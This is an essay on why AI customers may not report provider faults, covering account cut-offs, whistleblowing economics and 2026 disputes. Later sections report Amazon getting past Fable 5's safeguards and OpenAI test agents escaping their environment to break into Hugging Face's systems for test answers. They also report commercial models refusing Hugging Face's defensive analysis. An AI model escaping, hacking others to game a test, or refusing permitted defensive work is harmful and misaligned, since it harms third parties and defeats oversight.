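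Security researchers may also depend on special permissions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests, and that OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a more permissive version. A researcher who lost vetted status would keep an ordinary account, but the model might refuse to do the work. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says access should "scale with trust", and the company has set aside $10 million in API credits for defenders. The provider decides whom it trusts. Anyone it leaves out of its next programme may never learn why, and the decision is very hard to challenge.

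### How quickly could the firm leave?

Two 2025 surveys by investors give a rough idea of how many firms have a second model ready. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, surveyed 100 chief information officers and found that 37% were using five or more models. But many used different models for different jobs, and some said that products built around agents, which carry out long chains of steps, had become harder to move to another model. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, found that 11% of the teams it surveyed had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider.

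These figures don't show whether teams stayed because they were content or because moving was too much work. Neither survey covered whether a firm could replace its main model within a month, which is the time it would have if Anthropic ended its contract without a breach. If the drafting firm needed three months to rebuild and test its product, it would have nothing to sell for two months.

An open-weight model offers more independence because its developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy that the developer can't switch off. Menlo found that such models handled 13% of its respondents' AI work in mid-2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) gave two reasons why more companies don't rely on them: companies would have to run their own infrastructure, and Claude seemed well ahead at programming and automation. The drafting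 firm might do better to use an open-weight model only for checking citations, which is much simpler than writing a court filing. It would still depend on its provider for the rest of the product.

Buying the same model from an intermediary offers limited protection against a cutoff. In June 2025, Anthropic cut back access for Windsurf, which makes a programming tool. Windsurf still had some capacity through other suppliers, but too little to meet demand. Its users could also connect their own Anthropic accounts. For the drafting firm, that would mean asking every small law practice to open an account with the provider and pay a separate bill.

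### The test for retaliation

Showing that a provider retaliated for a report to an authority would require evidence that the customer made the report, that the provider knew about it, and that the provider then reduced the customer's access because of it. The provider's reason is the hardest part to prove. The best evidence would be an internal message giving that reason. Without one, it would help to show that other customers broke the same rule and kept their accounts, or that the provider skipped its usual warning. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a report may reveal a real breach by the customer.

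| Who lost access | When | Notice | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Southen, an artist, at Midjourney | Around the start of 2024 | None reported | None reported | Midjourney banned his later accounts too |
| Windsurf, at Anthropic | June 2025 | Less than a week | OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf; limited capacity | Access returned under a different buyer |
| OpenAI, at Anthropic | August 2025 | None reported | Breach of terms | Anthropic kept safety testing open |
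| FoloToy, a toymaker, at OpenAI | November 2025 | None reported | Breach of policies | Apparently back the same month |
| Belo, a company with over 60 Claude accounts, at Anthropic | April 2026 | None beforehand | Unspecified policy breach | Back after 15 hours |
| Five security researchers, at OpenAI | August 2026 | None reported | Technical error | OpenAI told one that the fault was its own |

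There is no public sign that any of them had reported the provider to an authority before losing access, so the cases are evidence of how providers use their power in general. The sample is also skewed, because outsiders mostly hear of a cut-off when the customer complains publicly.

### Cut-offs between rivals

Windsurf is the clearest case because Anthropic openly gave a commercial reason. Within days of Bloomberg reporting that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who thought "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf replied that it had been willing to pay for the capacity.

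Later events support Kaplan's main explanation. Windsurf's sale to OpenAI fell through, and Cognition bought Windsurf in July 2025 and announced that it again had full access to Claude. Anthropic probably would not have restored access so soon if a shortage of computing power had been the main problem.

In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers were using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in breach of its terms, which forbid customers to use the service to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so it could evidently separate safety testing from a commercial dispute.

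A dispute between two of the largest AI companies is weak evidence of how either would treat a small customer that complained. Windsurf's case is more worrying for small firms, because it lost most of its supply within a week over a deal that had not closed. A firm in Windsurf's position would have had an obvious reason to complain to a regulator about its supplier. If it had done so just before the takeover news, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the supplier cut its access because of the complaint or the takeover.

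### The teddy bear

The Singapore company FoloToy sold an AI teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When researchers at the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, tested it and two other toys for children aged 3 to 12, Kumma explained how to light matches and discussed sexual fetishes. The following week, OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy stopped selling all its toys (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*).

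OpenAI had good reason to suspend FoloToy. Its policies forbid any use that endangers or sexualises minors, and a toy that tells small children how to strike a match should not stay on sale during a legal dispute. The suspension was not retaliation, because FoloToy had not reported anybody, and PIRG, which had, did not lose access to anything.

This case is still the most instructive one for the drafting firm. OpenAI's model produced Kumma's answers, but FoloToy had chosen the model and put it in a toy for small children. Once the fault became public, OpenAI treated it as FoloToy's breach of policy. A firm that reports a fault in its own product provides the same kind of evidence about itself, because the drafting firm would be telling the authorities that its software had recorded checks that never took place. Anthropic's terms, for instance, make customers responsible for evaluating the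 model's output and require them to warn their users to verify factual statements. If the firm had let lawyers rely on the log without that warning, the provider could respond with its own complaint against the firm.

A second supplier would not have solved FoloToy's problem. Customers could already choose other models for its Kumma bear through a web portal, but when PIRG tested one from the French company Mistral, the bear told testers where to find knives, pills and matches. FoloToy still took every toy off the market. Replacement models were also scarce. The direct Gemini API, for example, excludes products aimed at people under 18.

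The suspension did not last long. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found that FoloToy had resumed sales after about a week of checks and that its portal now offered two of OpenAI's newest models. Neither company replied when he asked whether OpenAI had formally restored access. FoloToy probably changed models, tightened its filters and got its account back. That should reassure a firm that can repair its product quickly, but it is less reassuring if the fault lies in the model and only the provider can repair it.

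### Mistakes and unexplained bans

Belo's case is more troubling in one respect, because the company seems to have had nothing to fix. On a Friday in April 2026, Anthropic locked Belo's staff out of more than 60 Claude accounts. Its message cited a breach of the usage policy but did not say which rule Belo had broken or how, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. About 60 employees lost the conversation histories and connected tools they used every day. Patricio Molina, Belo's chief executive, protested on social media. Anthropic restored access 15 hours later and said the ban had been a false positive.

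Tom's Hardware could not establish whether the public outcry had sped this up. If it did, publicity worked as an informal appeal. A firm that had complained to the Commission in confidence could not use publicity so freely, because telling the public that it had lost its account over the complaint would reveal that it had complained.

Researchers had a similar experience in August 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced this programme, which gives approved security specialists fuller use of the company's most capable models. Five researchers told TechCrunch that they had lost their access. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* relays OpenAI's reply to one of them, which called the loss "an issue on our end".

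Error is a plausible explanation for both episodes. Automated systems that screen many accounts sometimes make mistakes, and neither Belo nor the researchers are known to have angered the company beforehand. But outsiders have only the provider's word that these were errors. If one of the five researchers had filed a damaging report the week before, OpenAI could have given the same explanation, and it might have been true.

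### The artist Midjourney banned

An older case comes closest to retaliation. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the work in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. Midjourney banned Southen after he made his first results public. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too.

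Midjourney banned Southen soon after he exposed the problem. However, he had published his findings rather than taken them to an authority, and Midjourney may have banned him over the copying his tests produced or his use of new accounts. The case is good evidence that a company will ban a critic who embarrasses it, but weaker evidence of its motive. Bans on researchers later led to proposals for a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith research from account bans or legal action.

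In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", after they accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). Customers may draw their own conclusions about how the company takes criticism, but the dismissals of employees are not evidence of how it treats customers.

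### Why the drafting firm would still worry

The drafting firm has seen that Anthropic could shut out a whole company on a mistaken suspicion, and that OpenAI could hold a toymaker responsible for what OpenAI's own model had said. An accidental suspension would cost the firm as much as a deliberate one, and if it came soon after a complaint, the firm could not find out which it was.

A firm could also lose access to a model if its complaint succeeds. The AI Act allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and government decisions of this kind can take effect quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after releasing them to comply with an order from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. Fable was still unavailable two weeks later. The Winnipeg Free Press account of the dispute mentions research on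 Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. The Commission would be very unlikely to withdraw a model over skipped citation checks, but a firm that had found something much worse would have to consider the possibility.

A provider under investigation would take a considerable risk by closing the complainant's account, particularly if the Commission already knew the company's name. The bad publicity over Belo and Windsurf must also have lost Anthropic some goodwill. These risks probably deter a provider from an abrupt, visible cut-off more than from withdrawing a discount or withholding an invitation, which the Commission might never hear about.

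FoloToy's experience suggests that the drafting firm could first add its own citation check that doesn't depend on the model and correct the logs it has already given to customers. Its product would then be safe whatever the provider did, and the provider would find it harder to accuse the firm of negligence. But this would solve the problem only for the firm, not for the hospitals and banks that use the same model.

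## How does fear of losing access change which problems get reported?

Fear of losing access hides rare faults much more than common ones. If hundreds of customers run into a fault, a few of them can probably risk losing access to report it. But if only two or three have seen it, and all of them need the provider, the authority may never hear of it.

### What a report is worth to the firm

The drafting firm gains from complaining if

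B > c + p × L

where B is the benefit the firm expects from its complaint, c is the cost of preparing it, p is the probability that the provider retaliates, and L is what the firm would then lose. The firm has to guess p, because it has no documented case of such retaliation to go by.

B, the complaining firm's own benefit, is small because most of the benefit goes to other customers. Suppose a repair is worth an average of €25,000 to each of a provider's 100 customers, and complaining carries an expected loss of €100,000. The customers together would gain €2.5 million, so the complaint would be worthwhile for them as a group. But the firm that complains bears the whole loss and gains only about €25,000. B is even smaller if the firm doubts that the authority will act, or if the firm could get the same repair by writing to the provider's support team.

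Each customer may also hope that another will report. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, tested this with a bargaining game in which only some players knew how much money there was to share. When the sum was small, these insiders gained by revealing it, because outsiders might otherwise mistake a fair offer for a stingy one and reject it. When the sum was large, insiders had only altruistic reasons to reveal it. According to the working-paper version, insiders often left reporting to others when their reasons were purely altruistic, but not when they expected to profit from reporting, even though waiting could have earned them more.

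A firm that is losing clients over skipped citation checks may therefore report the problem regardless of what other firms do. If it only suspects that the same fault endangers hospital patients, it is more likely to assume that a hospital will report it. But even a large private loss may not lead a firm to report. A business survey discussed in *Beaten by Bribery* (2008) found that firms rarely reacted to corruption that had cost them important contracts, and lack of proof was not the main reason they gave for not reacting.

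### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a provider has 100 business customers, and 90 of them rely on it completely. Each of the 90 thinks there is a 2% chance that complaining would cost it €5 million, so its expected cost is €100,000. The other ten have a second supplier ready and expect complaining to cost them only €5,000 each. The benefit of complaining is spread evenly across customers, from zero to €50,000.

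None of the 90 dependent customers reports, because even the one with the most to gain would gain only half of what it expects to lose. Nine of the other ten report, because only those that would gain less than €5,000 stay silent. A customer picked at random therefore has a 9% chance of reporting a fault it sees. If ten customers see the fault and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. With 25 witnesses, it is 91%. If all 100 customers could switch, a single witness would have a 90% chance of reporting.

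Slightly reducing the perceived risk may not lead to any more reports. If the dependent customers believed the risk was 1% rather than 2%, their expected cost would fall to €50,000, but still none would report. At 0.5%, half of them would. Real firms are probably more cautious than these, because losing €5 million, about two years of the drafting firm's revenue, could close the business.

The example also gives every witness the same risk, so it overstates how often faults that few customers see would be reported. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) points out that if only a few employees knew about a problem, the investigation itself can reveal who probably reported it. The same is true of customers. Suppose a provider under investigation has a 20% chance of cutting off one of the customers it suspects, picked at random. With ten suspects, each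 faces the 2% risk in the example. With 50 suspects, the risk falls to 0.4% and the expected cost to €20,000, so even among dependent customers, 60% would report. A customer that was the only witness would face the full 20% risk, an expected loss of €1 million.

### Faults that only testers see

Very few outsiders see the faults that appear before a model's release. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe their models' tests and behaviour. The developers had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside groups appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of the groups that helped evaluate their models.

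These groups also need the developer's permission to test its next model. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies give access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He blamed the same problem for short testing windows and limited API access. Chan described an incentive but gave no example of a finding that anyone had held back.

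Uninvited researchers worry instead about being banned for breaking the terms of service. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes notices in which the social media company X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. X may have wanted only the money, but few university groups could pay that much. The paper suggests that researchers with official access to a platform may hesitate to publish public data they collected without its help, for fear of losing that access.

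### What silence proves

When customers rarely report faults, a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 models have a certain serious fault. Five customers see each fault, each has a 9% chance of reporting it, as in the example, and nobody reports a fault that does not exist. About 75 of the faulty models will draw at least one complaint. The authority will hear nothing about the other 125 or the 800 sound models. A model with no complaints therefore still has about a 13.5% chance of being faulty (125 out of 925), compared with 20% for all models.

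If every customer could switch providers, and so reported 90% of the time, silence from five witnesses would lower the chance that a fault exists to about one in 400,000. Silence from 25 witnesses who each report only 9% of the time would lower it to about 2%. An authority can therefore treat silence as some evidence against a fault that many customers would notice, but it needs to know roughly how many would notice it and how many of those could switch. Complaint forms cannot provide this information because only customers who complain fill them in.

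Complaint counts can also lead inspectors to the wrong company. Suppose one provider has 40 faults, each seen by a single customer with a 5% chance of reporting it. Another has four faults, each seen by a single customer with a 90% chance of reporting it. On average, the first provider receives two complaints and the second receives 3.6, although the first has ten times as many faults.

### Why acting on every report can backfire

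The analysis so far treats the provider's threat as a fixed number. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel asked how a wrongdoer would choose its threats if it knew how the authority responded to reports. In their model, a monitor knows what a possible wrongdoer has done and can report to an authority, which can't verify the report. The wrongdoer can threaten to punish the monitor if the authority intervenes.

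Suppose the AI Office investigated skipped citation checks whenever a customer complained about them, and never otherwise. The provider would then know from any investigation that a customer had complained. If the drafting firm was the only customer that knew about the skipped checks, the provider would also know whom to punish, even if the AI Office never released the name. The firm could eliminate that risk by keeping quiet.

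If the threat of losing access deterred every complaint, there would be no investigation, and the provider would never have to lose a paying customer by carrying out the threat. It could therefore make the threat severe at no cost to itself. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an authority that responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them, and that it has to blur the link between reports and interventions, for example by sometimes investigating without a complaint.

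The lack of documented retaliation against customers who went to an authority is not evidence of intimidation, but it doesn't rule intimidation out either. Journalists would find no cases if providers never retaliated, and they would also find none if customers were too frightened to report their providers.

Few complaints may also mean that intimidation is strong. A provider with more to hide would lose more from an investigation, so it has more reason to frighten its customers, and its complaint count could fall while its conduct got worse. Similarly, a doubling of complaints after a new law protected reporters would not show that faults had doubled. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an authority can still use unverifiable reports to judge its policies, provided it allows for how each policy changes what people are willing to report.

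The theory requires a threat that the monitor believes. Nobody has shown that an AI provider has threatened a customer, though a provider wouldn't have to say anything. A contract that lets the provider end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason may be enough to worry a small firm.

### A test with 2,245 garment workers

The best direct evidence that fear hides problems comes from a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) describes how Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 of the manufacturer's workers by phone about their supervisors. The researchers questioned some workers directly and others, chosen at random, using a method that let any worker credibly deny having complained.

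| Behaviour by the supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Reported with deniability |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% |

Fear changed the mix of complaints as well as the number. Reports of threats were about a third higher than under direct questioning, while reports of physical and sexual harassment were roughly four times as high. A manager relying on direct questions would have thought threats were more than six times as common as physical harassment, when the better estimate was between two and three times.

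Because deniability was randomly assigned, this is good evidence that it caused the difference. But the workers were answering a confidential survey, whereas companies would be signing a complaint, and harassment carries a stigma that a software fault does not. The survey supports the general claim that people hold back some true reports when others could trace them, but it doesn't measure how many reports AI customers hold back. Laboratory tests in Chassang and Zehnder's *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* also found that deniability improved the information people gave, although the results qualified some of the theory's predictions.

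### Witnesses who watch one another

The figures of 61% and 91% in the invented example depend on customers deciding independently, but one rumour could stop them all from reporting. Suppose that half the time, everybody has heard that the provider punished a complainant, and nobody reports. The other half of the time, each witness reports with probability 18%. The average reporting rate is still 9%, but the chance that the authority hears of a fault cannot exceed 50%, however many customers see it.

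The authority may also want a second complaint before it acts. The table shows how each change affects the chance that it receives enough complaints to act.

| Customers who see the fault | Independent witnesses, one report needed | Independent witnesses, two reports needed | Shared rumour, one report needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 38% | 7% | 31% |
| 10 | 61% | 23% | 43% |
| 25 | 91% | 67% | 50% |

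Requiring two reports can also make each witness less willing to come forward. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) analyses a wrongdoer with two possible victims or witnesses. Accusing the wrongdoer harms them more if the accusation fails, so when conviction requires both accusations, each wants to speak only if the other will. The wrongdoer responds by committing at most one offence, so a witness who has seen an offence can expect the other to have seen none. True accusations become rarer, and all accusations become less credible. A provider that misled one customer at a time would benefit in the same way.

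Witnesses may also stay silent to protect themselves. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, argues that colleagues in British hospitals often fail to support a whistleblower they privately believe because giving evidence invites scrutiny of their own conduct. When a problem is widespread, everyone who could testify faces this risk. He shows in a formal model that protecting whistleblowers' jobs can produce more reports without making managers accept more of them, because colleagues still have a reason to keep quiet.

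His work is theoretical, but it fits the drafting firm's situation well. To confirm the skipped checks, another firm would have to admit that its own product had logged checks that never ran. So the claim that common faults surface holds best for faults that do not embarrass the customers who find them.

### What retaliation costs the provider

A provider that cuts off a complainant loses a paying customer and perhaps the trust of others. The online marketplace eBay offers some evidence on whether these losses prevent retaliation. Until May 2008, an eBay seller could answer a buyer's bad rating by rating the buyer badly. eBay then stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback. According to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2014), eBay argued that retaliation drove buyers away more than a bad transaction did.

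Some sellers had retaliated anyway, presumably because eBay bore most of the loss when a buyer left. After the change, buyers left more negative feedback, and the sellers who had first opposed it most strongly put more effort into their service. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) found in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that the market's overall quality improved.

An AI provider has more reason for restraint than an eBay seller, because it suffers all the damage when its customers lose trust in it. Punishing one customer is also risky, because it frightens others only if they hear about it, in which case the authority probably will too. But customers may still fear a quiet punishment, and p in the formula depends on what they fear.

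### Complaints from rivals

The calculation about silence left out false complaints, which a competitor might file with little to fear if it didn't rely on the provider. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival reports a fault, whether or not the model has it. A complaint would then raise the chance of a fault from 20% to 83% if all five witnesses could switch supplier, but only to 67% if each witness reports just 9% of the time. Fear deters honest customers but not rivals, so the authority has less reason to believe the complaints it receives.

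The EU's downstream channel excludes rivals that are not downstream providers, but a company that builds on the provider's model and also competes with it could still use the channel.

An authority could guard against false complaints by requiring a second one before it acts. Pei and Strulovici find that requiring two accusations works better when false accusations are likely or wrongful convictions are hard to tolerate, and that otherwise each accusation should add to the chance of conviction. In the Bangladeshi factory, a second worker came forward in only 8% to 17% of the teams where at least one had reported, depending on the kind of harassment, so a rule requiring two complaints would have missed most of the cases. An authority could instead test the model after a single complaint. For a fault like the skipped citation checks, which appears in about one long document in sixty, a few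 hundred test documents would probably show whether the complaint was true.

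## When do parties that depend on a provider report it anyway?

In June 2026 Amazon warned US officials about a weakness in an Anthropic model, although it had invested billions in Anthropic and sold Anthropic's models to its own customers. A month later Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed a break-in that turned out to have been carried out by OpenAI's software. Neither company had much reason to fear losing access to a model, because Anthropic needed Amazon too much to punish it and Hugging Face could use a model that it ran itself.

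### Amazon's call to Washington

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was unusually good at hacking, but stronger safeguards against misuse. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's researchers found a way past those safeguards and promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He added that other companies' models worried him too. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. The difference matters because a company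 that answers an official's question can tell its supplier that it didn't start the conversation.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it didn't describe.

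The Commerce Department's export order arrived shortly after 5 p.m. and required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it had shut off both models for everyone by 10 p.m., about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

Jassy's warning was probably not the only cause. Anthropic and the government had been fighting for months over military use of Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. An authority that did not already want to act might have taken much longer to respond to the same warning.

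### Was the finding serious?

Amazon had got Fable to do something that its safeguards normally blocked. The dispute was about whether this helped attackers.

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee, to review Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the researchers had gotten the model to do ordinary defensive work, and that trying to block such work would make the model less useful to defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. The letter is weaker evidence about the finding than about the order, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

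Anthropic then ran its own tests. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws. Fable had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

Officials disagreed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the weakness and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". An official added that rival models were less capable than Mythos and so did not pose the same threat. That is a partial answer to Anthropic's tests, because people who got past the safeguards once might later reach abilities that weaker models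 lack. But Anthropic found that Amazon's technique had exposed none of those abilities.

The administration also dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address what her review found. Anthropic had chosen her, and it ran the tests while trying to get its product back on sale. Neither the review nor the tests are fully independent, but both are more detailed than anything the government has published. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique, but it could not establish why they suspected this. On the public evidence, Amazon's finding was real but minor, and the shutdown was out of proportion to it.

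### How Fable came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after going offline. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised officials early access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, rapid notice of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

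Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. She was right about the drawback, though, because the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

There is no public sign that Anthropic punished Amazon. The two companies reviewed the finding together and began drafting a common severity scale for such weaknesses with Microsoft, Google and others. Amazon's cloud customers had to wait for Fable after Anthropic restored its own services, but so did Google's and Microsoft's. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues joked that their company had "snitched", while others regretted never getting to use Fable.

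The commercial ties continued as well. Anthropic's listing documents included a commitment to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) put Amazon's projected share of the company after the listing at 14.7%. Anthropic had already committed more than $100 billion before Jassy called anyone, so these figures are weaker evidence of forgiveness than of how hard it would have been for Anthropic to retaliate.

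### Why Amazon could afford to call

The drafting firm's provider would lose $25,000 a month by cutting the firm off, whereas Anthropic would have put its own operations at risk by cutting off Amazon. Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon's chips, as The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* points out, and Amazon sells Claude to business customers through its Bedrock platform. Cloud marketplaces, including Amazon's, supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Amazon could therefore treat the probability of retaliation as close to zero in the formula for when a report is worthwhile.

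Amazon's investment, by contrast, gave it a reason not to report Anthropic. In early June Fortune (2026) valued the stake at $74.2 billion on paper, so a 1% fall would have cost Amazon $742 million. The shares carried no votes, so Amazon's power over Anthropic came from chips and customers. Jassy may have expected a quiet fix that would cost Amazon nothing. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he foresaw the export controls.

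The route was also easy, because Jassy didn't have to fill in a form, cite a rule that Anthropic had broken or wait to hear whether his complaint was eligible. Amazon's spokesperson declined to discuss any conversation with the government, but by 14 June the press had named Jassy. Anthropic could probably have guessed who had complained, since Amazon had told it about the weakness first. Any customer that gives its provider a chance to repair a fault before going to an authority gives up its anonymity in the same way.

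### Smaller customers and interested callers

The drafting firm has no regular call with the White House and would have to use the Commission's signed form. After the dispute, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outside researchers can submit possible ways to get past Fable's safeguards. But those reports go to Anthropic, which decides how serious they are.

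A small customer might also fear the government's reaction more than the provider's. The shutdown probably did limited damage to most firms, because Fable was three days old and Anthropic's older models still worked. If officials had withdrawn the model that the drafting firm's product depends on, the firm would have lost about $127,000 in revenue over 19 days. A customer that expects such a response has a good reason not to report a minor fault. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

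The five unnamed companies may have been worried customers, or competitors with something to gain from Fable's absence. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes Jassy only as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Six calls in a day are not much stronger evidence than one if the callers were all passing on the same finding, and nobody outside the government knows whether they were.

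A reporter's motive matters less when someone else can reproduce the fault, as Anthropic did with the one Amazon found. A competitor can't easily fake a repeatable result, though it can exaggerate what the result means. In June, officials had no agreed way to judge what such a result meant. The draft severity scale would score a weakness on how far it takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

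A public scale would help small firms in particular, because officials could judge a report by its contents instead of by who called. But Anthropic and the large cloud companies are writing this one, and they have an interest in a high threshold for withdrawing a model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

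Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company described the attack, said it had told law enforcement, and promised to contact any partners or customers whose data was affected.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer and, according to its later technical report, wanted to know whether its own data there was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity inside its research systems. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again, because it had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have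 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered through this exchange that it was responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

On 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged unusual network activity from the same series of tests, but OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the tests. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It was the company best placed to see what its agents were doing, but it recognised the attack only after the victim had published an account of it.

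The public learned the details of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to release them. California's incident scheme played no part. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI thought it far from clear whether the breach triggered any existing incident-reporting duty.

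### What Hugging Face stood to lose

Fear of OpenAI can't have influenced the first disclosure, because Hugging Face didn't yet know that OpenAI was involved. Hiding the breach was also risky, since the attackers had reached internal data and credentials, and users might have left if they later found out.

It needed commercial models less than most firms do. When its team tried to analyse the attack with them, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. The team switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Without that option, the investigation would have depended on commercial providers, one of which might have been the company behind the attack.

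Hugging Face's actions after 20 July are better evidence, because by then it knew OpenAI was involved. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, was conciliatory at first and said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security specialists.

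Despite that access, Delangue publicly called for "radical transparency" on 25 July and said he had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Days later his company released a 23-page report on the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own announcement, as Fortune (2026) observed.

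Hugging Face had commercial reasons to speak too. Its business relies on openly shared models, and it said an open model did a job that closed ones had refused. It also stood to gain from OpenAI's embarrassment because of the request for computing power. But Hugging Face based its account on records from its own servers, and OpenAI confirmed the central facts.

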